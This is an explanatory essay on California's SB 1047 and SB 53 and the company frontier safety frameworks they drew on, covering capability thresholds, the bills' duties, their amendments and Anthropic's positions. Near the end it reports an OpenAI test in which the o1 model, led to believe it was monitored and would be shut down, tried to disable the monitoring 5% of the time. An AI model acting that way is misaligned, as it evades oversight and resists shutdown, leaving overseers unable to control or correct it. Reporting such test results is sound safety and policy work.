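# California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and the company AI safety frameworks they drew on

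## Company safety frameworks and the two California bills

A frontier safety framework is a document explaining how an AI developer tests its most capable models for catastrophic risks and what it will do if a test shows danger. "Frontier" refers to the most advanced models, the few that take the most computing power to train. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude models, published an early framework in September 2023. Two years later, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counted at least twelve companies with one, more than double the number at the start of 2025.

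California's legislature passed two bills to make this practice a legal duty. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047 in September 2024. A year later he signed its successor, Senate Bill 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The legal term for a company's frontier safety framework was "safety and security protocol" in SB 1047. SB 53 used the same term until amendments in September 2025 replaced it with "frontier AI framework".

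### One framework, from threshold to safeguard

Anthropic (2023) based its Responsible Scaling Policy on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which borrow loosely from the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Each level pairs a degree of dangerous ability with a set of precautions. ASL-1 covers systems that obviously pose no catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2 because it sometimes gave out dangerous information that was hard to find elsewhere, but too unreliably to add much risk. ASL-3 was the first level with very demanding conditions.

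A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a model triggers stated safeguards. Anthropic gave ASL-3 two thresholds, and reaching either was enough. A model met the misuse threshold if access to it would substantially raise the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with what people could already do with search engines and textbooks. It met the autonomy threshold if it succeeded half the time, in aggregate, on a list of tasks testing whether it could gather resources and keep itself running without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. SB 53 sets a far lower bar for "catastrophic risk," which covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident of a listed kind.

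A model below the threshold also counted as ASL-3 if further work could bring it up to the threshold for less than 1% of the original training cost. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who stole a model could probably undo that training cheaply. So Anthropic chose to measure what a model can do with its refusals removed.

Anthropic promised to test for ASL-3 abilities after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", and also every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. Effective compute is roughly the computation a model would have taken to train without any improvement in training methods, so better methods increase it just as a larger training run does. Anthropic also designed the tests to give warning before a model reached ASL-3 abilities, with a margin of about six times in effective compute.

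The sixfold safety margin is larger than the roughly fourfold growth possible between tests. If a model becomes dangerous at 6 units of effective compute, the alarm is set at 1 unit. A model just under the alarm at one test can have grown to about 4 units by the next. The alarm then goes off while the model is still a factor of 1.5 below the danger point, which gives staff time to finish testing while training continues. With a threefold margin, the model could have passed the danger point between tests.

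All of this assumes that ability grows fairly smoothly with compute and that the tests reveal everything a model can do. Anthropic conceded that nobody can guarantee the second assumption, because there is no way yet to establish a true upper bound on a generative model's capabilities.

If the ASL-3 security measures are ready when an alarm occurs, Anthropic activates them and continues training. If they are not, it pauses training while staff work out whether the test was too sensitive. If it was, they write a better test and amend the policy before resuming. If the model really is close to the threshold, training stays paused until the measures are in place. If the model has already passed the threshold, Anthropic locks down the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and convenes its chief executive and security chief to consider deleting them.

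Some precautions apply to training a model and others to releasing it. To train an ASL-3 model, Anthropic needed security good enough that criminal or terrorist groups would be unlikely to steal the weights and a hostile state could do so only at significant expense. To release one, it needed world-class experts to spend many dozens of hours per subject trying and failing to get the model to help cause a catastrophe. When it announced the policy, Anthropic (2023) stressed that it was committing not only to run this test but also to withhold any model that did badly.

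Everyone with a say in these decisions is part of Anthropic's own governance. A Responsible Scaling Officer checks that staff carry out the policy and reports each quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the board. The board approves any change to the policy after consulting the trust. The autonomy threshold includes a number, but the misuse threshold depends on the word "substantially". The company judged when a model had reached the misuse threshold, so the commitment to pause depended on that judgement.

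Anthropic has since replaced the 2023 text of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Much of version 3.1 (2026) covers a Frontier Safety Roadmap and a system of Risk Reports, and the notes on ASLs are in an appendix.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind published documents of the same type. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the company could release only models whose risk scored "medium" or below after safeguards, and could continue developing only those that scored "high" or below. OpenAI later reduced the scale to two thresholds, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. Google DeepMind calls its document the Frontier Safety Framework. Details differ between companies, but Bengio and colleagues repeatedly found the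 same elements: tests, thresholds, security for the model weights, and responses ranging from restricting access to pausing development.

When these three companies first issued their frameworks, no statute required them to have one or follow it, and no public authority was responsible for checking compliance. The record on voluntary promises is mixed. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of earlier commitments in which AI companies did best on marking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights, which Anthropic's ASL-3 precautions for training depend on. In February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) still described most risk management in the industry as voluntary, with a few jurisdictions beginning to write parts of it into law.

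### The bills and the people around them

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both bills. In California a bill can also have sponsors, outside organisations that help develop it and campaign for it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* lists three for the 2024 bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. SB 53 had the same sponsors except that the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

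SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety protocols before training, among other duties. According to Bustamante's timeline for the European Audiovisual Observatory, Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024, both houses had passed it by the end of the summer, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), Newsom agreed with Wiener that "Safety protocols must be adopted" but objected that the bill applied strict standards to large systems whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

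Newsom then convened a working group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. (Anthropic has since announced that Cuéllar will be its first Chief Global Affairs Officer.) Wiener drew on the group's report for SB 53, a narrower bill focused on disclosure. The legislature passed it in September 2025 and Newsom signed it on the 29th, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) presents the law as a response to the experts' report.

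SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which it defines as anyone who has trained, or begun training, a foundation model (a general-purpose model that others can adapt to many tasks) with more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had over $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. Only large frontier developers have to publish a framework.

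The developers did not all take the same position on the bills. Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes AI safety bill* reports that OpenAI strongly opposed SB 1047, while Elon Musk, the head of xAI, supported it. Anthropic supported SB 53, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis from the last days of the session.

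The trade associations were more consistent. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress all opposed SB 1047, as staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted at the time. The Chamber of Progress also opposed SB 53, while the other two opposed it unless it was amended. Committee staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the final amendments.

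### Codification, anticipatory compliance and additionality

Senator Scott Wiener's office promoted both bills partly on the grounds that they would change little. Wiener said in his office's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* that SB 1047 "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made". A year later, his staff made the same claim about SB 53 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision* and added that the bill would level the playing field between companies.

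Codification means writing an existing voluntary practice into law. Two other terms matter for judging such a law. Anticipatory compliance means adopting a practice because one expects a law to require it, whether to prepare for the law, influence it or forestall it. Additionality is what a measure changed compared with what would have happened without it.

If six of a town's ten restaurants print allergen lists on their menus and the council then requires all ten to do so, the council is codifying an existing practice. If two of the six owners had started printing lists only because they heard a rule was coming, they were complying in anticipation, one to be ready for the rule and the other in the hope of persuading the council that it was unnecessary.

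Counting menus before and after the rule gives an effect of four, since the number with lists rises from six to ten. That count is the same whatever would have happened without the rule. Those two owners would never have begun without the prospect of a rule. Suppose too that one of the other four would have dropped the list at the next reprint to save money. A town with no rule would then have had three lists instead of ten, so the rule's additionality is seven. If two of the four restaurants without lists were also about to add them because customers kept asking, the additionality falls to five.

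It is unclear whether AI companies wrote their safety frameworks because they expected a law. The order of events does not settle the question, since companies can act on a law they merely expect. Anthropic's statements from 2023 can be read in several ways. In its policy, Anthropic listed emerging government proposals in the UK, the EU and the US among its influences, along with the work of ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities. In the announcement, it said it hoped the policy would give policymakers useful inspiration. A company can borrow ideas from draft rules without feeling pressured by them, and it can try to shape a future law for good or self-serving reasons.

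The other question is who deserves credit when a law requires what firms already do. In a letter included in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the Secure AI Project and its allies told senators that companies were managing severe risks with no duty to inform the public about how they did it, but also that the bill's demands on large companies were minimal compared with what those companies were already doing voluntarily. If the companies would have kept up and followed their frameworks regardless, most of the credit for the practice belongs to them, and the law adds enforcement and covers developers that had no framework. If they wrote the frameworks because they expected legislation, or would have let them lapse once a competitor pulled ahead, legislators can claim some of the credit, even for a framework such as Anthropic's, which came out some months before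 Wiener introduced SB 1047.

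## SB 1047: what it required and how it was amended

SB 1047 changed a great deal between February 2024 and the end of August, when the legislature sent it to Newsom. The Senate passed it on 21 May. The Assembly's privacy committee proposed changes in June, and the Assembly Judiciary Committee approved the bill on 2 July, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024). In mid-August the Appropriations Committee sent it to the full Assembly with amendments that met many of Anthropic's objections. The Assembly passed it on 28 August with 48 votes in favour, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), and the Senate approved the final text the next day.

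### Which models the bill covered

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version Newsom vetoed, defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, if that much computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. Fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) produced a new covered model if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 the state's Government Operations Agency would have revised the operation thresholds every year, while the dollar thresholds would have risen only with inflation.

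Wiener's original bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024 and any model likely to perform about as well on standard benchmarks, regardless of training cost. Developers keep finding cheaper ways to reach a given level of performance, so the bill would have covered more models every year, eventually including those of small companies.

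A price test, by contrast, becomes less strict as the price of computing power falls. A model that cost $120 million to train in 2024 would fall outside the bill if trained after that price dropped by a fifth, though it would be just as capable. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports a related complaint from supporters of regulation, who thought that limiting the bill to the best-financed models weakened its original intent and longevity. The price test did give smaller companies certainty, since a startup could tell from its budget that the bill did not apply.

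The duties all concerned "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable severity counted too, but harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not. Anthropic's 2023 policy covered the same kinds of danger but set a much higher bar for a catastrophe.

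### Duties before training

SB 1047 required developers to meet several conditions before training a covered model. One was to have cybersecurity protections suited to the model's risks, including protections against skilled and well-funded attackers. Company frameworks already had similar requirements, such as Anthropic's precautions for training an ASL-3 model.

The developer also had to be able to promptly shut down the training run, the model and every derivative under its control. It had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. The duty covered only copies the developer controlled, so a company that had published its weights did not have to shut down other people's copies. The closest provision in Anthropic's 2023 policy was the plan to pause training and lock down the weights of a model that had passed a danger level. That plan responded to a test result,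 whereas SB 1047 required a shutdown capability for every covered model, dangerous or not, before training began.

The main duty was to write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to:

- set out protections that would satisfy the developer's duty to take reasonable care against critical harm;
- identify a testing procedure for judging whether the model, or versions derived from it, posed an unreasonable risk of such harm;
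- describe how the tests dealt with changes that someone might make after training, such as removing safeguards or adding tools;
- describe the conditions for a full shutdown and the procedure for amending the protocol;
- state its requirements objectively, and in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed them.

Most of these requirements resemble what the companies had already written in their safety frameworks. The tests for later changes to a model correspond to Anthropic's decision to measure what a model can do with its refusals removed. SB 1047 also required developers to put senior staff in charge of compliance, and Anthropic already had a Responsible Scaling Officer.

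The bill required that an outsider be able to check a developer's safety protocol. Anthropic would probably have had to rewrite its misuse threshold, which depended on the word "substantially", because an auditor could not "readily ascertain" whether a model had met it.

Developers had to implement the protocol as written, review it every year and publish it, redacting it only to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. The Attorney General could ask for the unredacted protocol. A developer that materially changed the protocol had 30 days to publish the new version.

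### Duties at release and afterwards

Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. It had to keep records of its tests detailed enough for others to replicate them, take reasonable care to put safeguards in place, and try to make the model's actions traceable to the model. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it internally for anything except training, evaluation or complying with the law.

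OpenAI and Anthropic had also promised to withhold dangerous models, but each company measured risk on its own scale and judged the results itself. SB 1047 used a legal standard, "unreasonable risk," and the Attorney General could ask a court to decide whether a developer had complied.

The rest of the bill had no real precedent in company frameworks, because it depended on public authorities. From 2026, a developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the audit report. In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had proposed that audits start in 2028, but the legislature moved the start date two years earlier. Companies had worked with outside testers, but none had submitted to auditors who followed state rules.

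Each year, a developer's chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign a statement of compliance to the Attorney General. The statement had to assess the risk that following the protocol would not be enough to prevent critical harm. Developers had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, such as theft of the weights or a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Cloud providers had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. Developers could not stop employees from taking concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or punish them for doing so.

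The Government Operations Agency would have written binding rules for auditors and non-binding guidance on safety, both subject to approval by a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The governor would have appointed five members: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Legislative leaders would have appointed the other four, two of them academics. The bill barred members from having a financial interest in a company that the board regulated.

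For a first violation, the maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for any later violation. For a model at the $100 million threshold, those limits were $10 million and $30 million. SB 53's maximum is $1 million, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in 2025. The original version of SB 1047 had used a larger base, the whole cost of developing the model apart from labour.

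### What Anthropic asked for

On 23 July 2024 Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, that it would support the bill if the legislature amended it. It approved of what it called the bill's "safety core", the idea that companies should have a plan like the ones most leading developers already had, be honest with the public about it, and have some incentive to make it work. It thought most of the opposition was to other provisions, many unrelated to catastrophic risk.

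Anthropic listed six main changes and some smaller ones. The table compares fifteen of them with the bill the legislature passed in August.

| Anthropic's request | Bill passed in August | Granted? |
|---|---|---|
| Allow enforcement before harm only for a missing protocol, false statements about it, or an imminent catastrophic risk | Percentage penalties require harm or an imminent threat, but the Attorney General can seek an injunction for any violation | Partly |
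| Treat the quality of the protocol as a factor in judging "reasonable care" | One of four listed factors | Yes |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division, a new state regulator, and let the Government Operations Agency raise the coverage threshold | Division gone; the agency updates thresholds but also writes audit rules and safety guidance | Partly |
| Drop uniform public pricing for models and cloud computing | Gone | Yes |
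| Drop customer checks by cloud providers | Still there | No |
| Limit whistleblower protection to false statements and breaches of the protocol | Also covers breaches of other safety duties, and unreasonable risks from any AI model | No |
| Expect less precise and reproducible descriptions of tests | Replicable detail goes in the pre-release records, "as and when reasonably possible" | Partly |
| Make sure outsiders can test a model before release | Exception for "reasonable evaluation" | Yes |
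| Remove perjury and criminal penalties | Civil penalties only | Yes |
| Exclude national security operations from "critical harm" and delete the catch-all | Catch-all still there; an exception only where the duties strictly conflict with a federal contract | No |
| Publish a redacted protocol instead of filing it with the Frontier Model Division | Redacted version public; Attorney General can request the full one | Yes |
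| Take contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Still included | No |
| Count fine-tuning as a new model at $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | More than $10 million and at least 3 × 10^25 operations | Partly |
| Replace deletion of a model's weights with secure storage of a few copies | No mention of either | Partly |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents | 72 hours | No |

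Some of these verdicts are debatable. Anthropic proposed a fine-tuning threshold of 10% of the original model's cost, while the amended bill set it at $10 million. The two are equal for a model that cost $100 million, but for a $1 billion model, Anthropic's threshold would have been $100 million. The amended bill no longer listed deleting the weights as a remedy, but a court could still order "any other relief" that it thought appropriate.

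The even split is consistent with Anthropic's (2024) letter to Newsom on 21 August, in which the company placed the amended bill "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". Wiener said that the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account (Los Angeles Times, 2024).

In July Anthropic had said it would support the bill only if the legislature made all the changes it requested. In August it told Newsom that the benefits now "likely outweigh" the costs, but that it was not certain. It was still concerned about the injunctions, and about how the audits, the state's guidance and the duty of reasonable care would fit together. On the day of the veto, the bill's sponsors (the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action) listed their supporters in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). They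 wrote that Anthropic considered the bill "good on balance", which was a fair summary but left out Anthropic's uncertainty.

### From enforcement before harm to liability after it

Most of Anthropic's requests reflected its concern about when the state could step in. The July version allowed the state to sue a developer for an inadequate protocol before any harm had occurred. Anthropic thought this might suit a mature industry with known best practices, but that best practices in AI safety were still being researched and the state could easily choose the wrong ones. It proposed that the state require companies to publish a protocol and be honest about it, but let them decide what it contained. Under this proposal, a developer would share liability for a catastrophe if a poor protocol had materially contributed to it.

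Anthropic argued for developer liability by contrasting AI systems with laptops. If a terrorist used a laptop to plan an attack, no court would blame the manufacturer, which had no realistic way of preventing it. AI systems differ because developers can train them to refuse. Anthropic concluded that developers had a duty to investigate how people might misuse their models and to take reasonable measures to prevent it.

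The August amendments moved a long way in this direction. Under the original bill, any violation could lead to penalties, but a court could grant an injunction only in response to harm or an imminent risk. By August, injunctions were available for any violation, while the percentage penalties for developers applied only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The Attorney General was also no longer required to sue over suspected violations, but could choose to.

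In one respect, the legislature limited enforcement more than Anthropic had asked. Anthropic wanted the state to keep its enforcement powers against a company that failed to write, publish or implement a protocol, or that lied about it. Under the final text, a developer that published no protocol would have faced no percentage penalty unless harm or an imminent threat resulted. The Attorney General could have obtained a court order requiring it to publish one, and could also have recovered legal costs.

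Liability after the event suits an uncertain science, since companies can choose their own methods and pay damages if they choose badly. It is weaker at deterring catastrophes, because a company can't lose more than it owns and an accident that killed thousands could cost far more than that. It also doesn't deter a developer that sincerely thinks the risk is negligible. Anthropic regarded this as an advantage, because people sceptical of catastrophic risk could decline to prepare for it "at their own peril". But the public would be in danger too, which is the best argument for keeping the injunctions that Anthropic disliked.

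### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

The standard for judging a developer's precautions also loosened in several steps. The February bill exempted a developer from most of its other duties if, before training, the developer could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. This determination had to allow for a safety margin and for later modifications, and the developer had to certify it to the Frontier Model Division under penalty of perjury. One way to make the determination was to show that the model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model that clearly lacked dangerous abilities.

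An earlier version of the bill exempted developers from its duties if they certified that they could "exclude the possibility" that a model had the capability or would come close to it, which is difficult for a model that does not exist yet. In the 5 June version, the California Legislature changed the standard to "provide reasonable assurance." That month the Assembly's privacy committee proposed abolishing the exemption. The final text does not include it, so developers no longer had to make this difficult certification and could not avoid the duties by certifying that a model was safe.

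Since February, the bill had required a developer's protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that, if the developer followed it, either the model would have no hazardous capability or the safeguards would be enough to prevent critical harm. In August, this requirement became a duty of reasonable care. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, published on the bill's campaign site, defines reasonable care as the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation and describes it as the most common standard in existing tort liability, the law under which people sue over injuries.

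Suppose a developer runs every known test for help with biological weapons, hires good experts to look for more, finds nothing and releases the model. Six months later, someone finds a new prompting method that gets past the safeguards. Under a standard of assurance, the natural question is whether the protocol was good enough to support the promised result, while under a standard of care it is whether a sensible developer would have done more, given what people knew at the time. The developer has a better chance under the standard of care. The difference may be small in practice, since both standards depend heavily on what counts as "reasonable", and no court ever applied either version.

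The ban on release didn't change in the same way. It applied whenever an unreasonable risk of critical harm existed, and its wording included no defence for careful developers. In principle, a company could have taken every reasonable precaution and still broken the law by releasing the model.

### How much industry practice counted

The final bill listed four considerations for courts deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care: the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it had followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. All four were "relevant but not conclusive", so a court could find that a developer had not taken reasonable care even if its protocol was as good as those of the other companies.

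The bill called for comparisons between companies from the start. The February version required the Frontier Model Division to draft model jury instructions for lawsuits, and to consider whether a developer's protocol was inferior, comparable or superior to its peers' safety policies. It also gave industry practice a much stronger role. Unless a model qualified for the exemption, its developer had to implement all "covered guidance", including safety practices and testing procedures used by developers of comparable models. A developer that relied on the exemption could not overlook a risk that a rival had already identified, because the bill treated such a risk as foreseeable.

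Read literally, the February bill would have required developers to take precautions that a competitor had adopted voluntarily. If Anthropic tested its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a rival with a comparable model might have had to do so too. A company could therefore have slowed its competitors by adopting expensive precautions, and companies that disliked regulation would have had a reason to keep good practices to themselves. By August, the bill required developers only to "consider" industry best practices and guidance from federal and state bodies, and a rival's stricter protocol was a factor a court could weigh rather than a requirement.

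Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) lists adherence to safety standards from NIST, the federal standards agency, among the elements of reasonable care. Under the bill, however, developers only had to consider NIST's guidance, and compliance with it was not one of the four factors courts would weigh.

The remaining comparison could have raised standards or kept them low. A developer whose protocol was much weaker than its peers' would have had a serious problem in court, which gave it a reason to catch up. But if a group of developers all had weak protocols, each could have called its own "comparable". Much would have depended on whether judges also considered the quality of the protocols themselves.

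### Whether a promise changes once a court can judge it

Wiener called the bill a "commonsense measure", according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. His claim that it codified existing promises had a factual basis. In July, Anthropic had described the bill's protocols as "broadly similar in spirit" to its own policy and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a smaller developer, Magic. Anthropic added that 16 companies had committed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publishing such frameworks.

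The argument holds for the protocol, the testing, the security measures and, roughly, the decision to withhold a dangerous model. It doesn't hold for the audits, the signed statements, the 72-hour reports, the checks on cloud customers or the state board, because no company had promised any of these. Companies with frameworks also disagreed about the bill. Magic supported it, according to its sponsors, while OpenAI strongly opposed it.

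Developers had a better objection than the extra duties, and it applied even to the part of the bill that copied their own documents. A company can fix mistakes in a voluntary policy. Anthropic's leaders spent months drafting theirs, and applying it to a product launch still "uncovered many ambiguities". Anthropic compared such policies to wet clay and warned that rigid rules might lock the industry into poor practices. Once a policy can be enforced in court, a judge decides what an ambiguous sentence means, and may give it a meaning the company never intended.

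SB 1047 required developers to implement their protocols as written, which gave them a reason to promise less. A company that promised to test its models every three months and missed a date would have broken the law, while one that promised only yearly tests could have tested less often and complied. The resulting protocols might have had the same headings as the companies' voluntary frameworks but weaker commitments.

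The August text had some protection against both problems. Developers could amend their protocols at any time if they published the new version, and they had to review them every year, which makes the worry about locking in poor practices less convincing. An unambitious protocol would also have counted against its developer in court, both on quality and in comparison with other companies' protocols. But the bill still demanded objective, checkable requirements. This would have pushed developers towards commitments that an auditor could easily verify, such as a number of tests or a date, and these may not be the precautions that matter most.

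Supporters of the bill answered that courts could already judge developers. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in injury lawsuits, and the bill left other laws in place, so a victim could have sued with or without SB 1047. A plaintiff might well have used a company's published framework as evidence of what the company considered careful. Anthropic accepted much of this, describing the bill with Anthropic's amendments as mostly a way to strengthen and clarify existing tort law. If so, the companies' promises had some legal weight before Wiener wrote the bill, and its main additions were annual audits and the Attorney General's power to act before anyone was hurt.

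On the day of the veto, Wiener said in the sponsors' statement that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public." This is in tension with his claim that the bill codified what companies were already doing. The bill would have changed little if companies were reliably doing those things, but a lot if their promises tend to fail, in which case they were right to expect a real constraint.

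Both claims can be true if developers differ. For a company that keeps its promises, enforcement would mostly have meant paperwork, plus some legal risk if an honest policy turned out to be unclear. The bill would have changed the behavior of a company that would otherwise have dropped its framework under commercial pressure or never written one. Anthropic made the same distinction to Newsom in August, saying that some companies still had no such policy, others were vague about theirs, and nothing stopped any of them from making misleading statements about their protocols or test results. It called the duty to adopt a protocol and be honest about it "a major improvement, with very little downside".

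That assessment is probably the best evidence against the developers' objection, at least for the amended bill. Anthropic knew from experience how ambiguous these policies could be, and it still thought compliance was feasible for companies like itself. It was not neutral, since a company with a working framework had less to fear than a rival that would have to write one. But its support was also qualified where the objection is strongest. It worried that auditors would have to measure compliance with a term as open-ended as "reasonable care", and that the Attorney General could seek an injunction over any part of the bill before harm occurred. In both cases, someone outside the company would have been judging an unsettled practice without a catastrophe to show that it had failed.

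The bill led companies to put their positions on regulation in writing. Wiener said after the veto that the debate had "forced" the major labs to be specific about the protections they could offer the public, and Anthropic's letters support his claim. By August 2024, Anthropic had told the state that the law should require developers like itself to publish a safety framework and be truthful about it, but let them decide its contents. It had also told Newsom that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, once best practices were better established.

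## From the veto to SB 53: how the second bill was drafted

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, but his veto message endorsed the part of the bill that most resembled company practice, the requirement that developers adopt safety protocols. He wrote that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, called for "severe consequences for bad actors", and accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing.

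Newsom objected mainly that SB 1047 covered models based on computing power and cost. He warned that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would have applied strict standards to large models even when people used them for basic functions, whether or not the models made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

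Meeting both objections in one bill is hard. SB 1047 covered too few models if small ones can be dangerous, and too many uses if routine uses of a large model are harmless. A law based directly on danger would need a way to measure it before a company trains a model. Computing power and cost are crude measures, but companies can at least estimate them in advance.

Newsom also thought the bill lacked evidence. He wanted a solution informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities" and asked Li, Chayes and Cuéllar to lead the work. Their group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, published a draft in March 2025 and its final report on 17 June.

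### The working group's evidence

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) set out principles for legislators without taking a position on any particular bill. It also reviewed what had changed since the veto, drawing much of its evidence for that review from developers' own safety documents.

In February 2025 Anthropic reported a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards. In May it applied additional safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an "early warning" threshold for help with cyberattacks. OpenAI wrote in April that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, which would cross its threshold for high risk. OpenAI had described a test in which researchers led its o1 model to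 believe that it was being monitored and would be shut down if it acted on its goal. The model tried to disable the monitoring 5% of the time.

Most of these statements depend on a threshold in a company's framework. Without a threshold such as ASL-3 or Google's "critical capability level", the companies would have had test scores to publish but no agreed point at which a score became alarming. The voluntary frameworks therefore gave legislators a document to copy and also helped produce the evidence that Newsom had found missing.

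That evidence has an obvious weakness because the developers chose the thresholds, ran most of the tests and wrote up the results. Bommasani and colleagues noted that many companies had published frameworks with thresholds that would trigger safety measures, but said only time would show whether the companies followed them.

Bommasani and colleagues' answer was "trust but verify". Developers know more about their models than anyone else, so the state should use their expertise, but independent people should be able to check their claims. They drew this lesson partly from the oil and tobacco industries. ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly described such projections as uncertain or speculative. Tobacco companies confirmed the harm of smoking in their own research and then campaigned to cast doubt on it. Bommasani and colleagues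 noted that AI companies need not share these motives, but argued that a company with private knowledge of a risk and a commercial interest in the product is a poor sole source of information, even if it is honest.

Disclosure is the "trust" half of the approach, and the authors did not think it was enough. They called transparency an instrumental goal that often needs separate ways to verify it. They also thought existing disclosure was low. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores 14 major developers on what they make public, gave them an average of 47% for information about risks and 31% for how they reduce those risks.

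### What the group recommended beyond company practice

Some of the group's recommendations were close to what the leading developers were doing. The group wanted them to publish their safety practices, their security measures for model weights and their pre-release test results. Companies already produced much of this information for their own use, so publishing it would add little burden. Limiting disclosure to factual information also has a legal advantage, because US courts are more likely to uphold a duty to disclose if the content is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the burden is modest.

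Bommasani and colleagues also gave an argument for making frameworks binding. They wrote that where competition discourages companies from taking part in safety frameworks, policy should ensure that developers "create and follow through on stated safety practices", which is close to the central duty of SB 53.

Other recommendations went further than any leading developer had gone:

- Independent evaluators should be able to test models, with legal protection from the companies. Many developers' terms of service prohibited this kind of research, and over 350 researchers and advocates had signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for a "safe harbor".
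- When a company did use outside testers, it should explain how much access they had, who paid them and what they were free to disclose.
- Developers should have to report harmful incidents to the government, and users should be able to.
- Whistleblower protection should perhaps cover more than breaches of the law, because an employee who reported that a company had released a model in violation of its own safety policy might be reporting nothing illegal.
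- Oversight should include models that a company uses only internally. Biosecurity rules already cover research inside laboratories, whether or not anyone releases the results.

The group also wanted more disclosure about where training data came from and how people used the models after release. SB 53 covers neither, and it does not include a safe harbour for independent researchers.

### A small bill grows in the Assembly

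Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025. The early version protected whistleblowers at AI companies and set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, which SB 1047 had also proposed. The Senate passed the bill 37–0 before Wiener added mandatory safety frameworks, so the vote doesn't show what senators thought of them.

He added them on 8 July, three weeks after the working group's final report. The new text required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to write, implement and publish a safety and security protocol that described "in specific detail" how they tested for and reduced catastrophic risks. They also had to publish a transparency report with each new model and their assessments of risks from internal use, and report critical safety incidents to the Attorney General within 15 days. Unlike SB 1047, the text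 contained no duty of reasonable care, no ban on releasing dangerous models and no requirement to be able to shut a model down.

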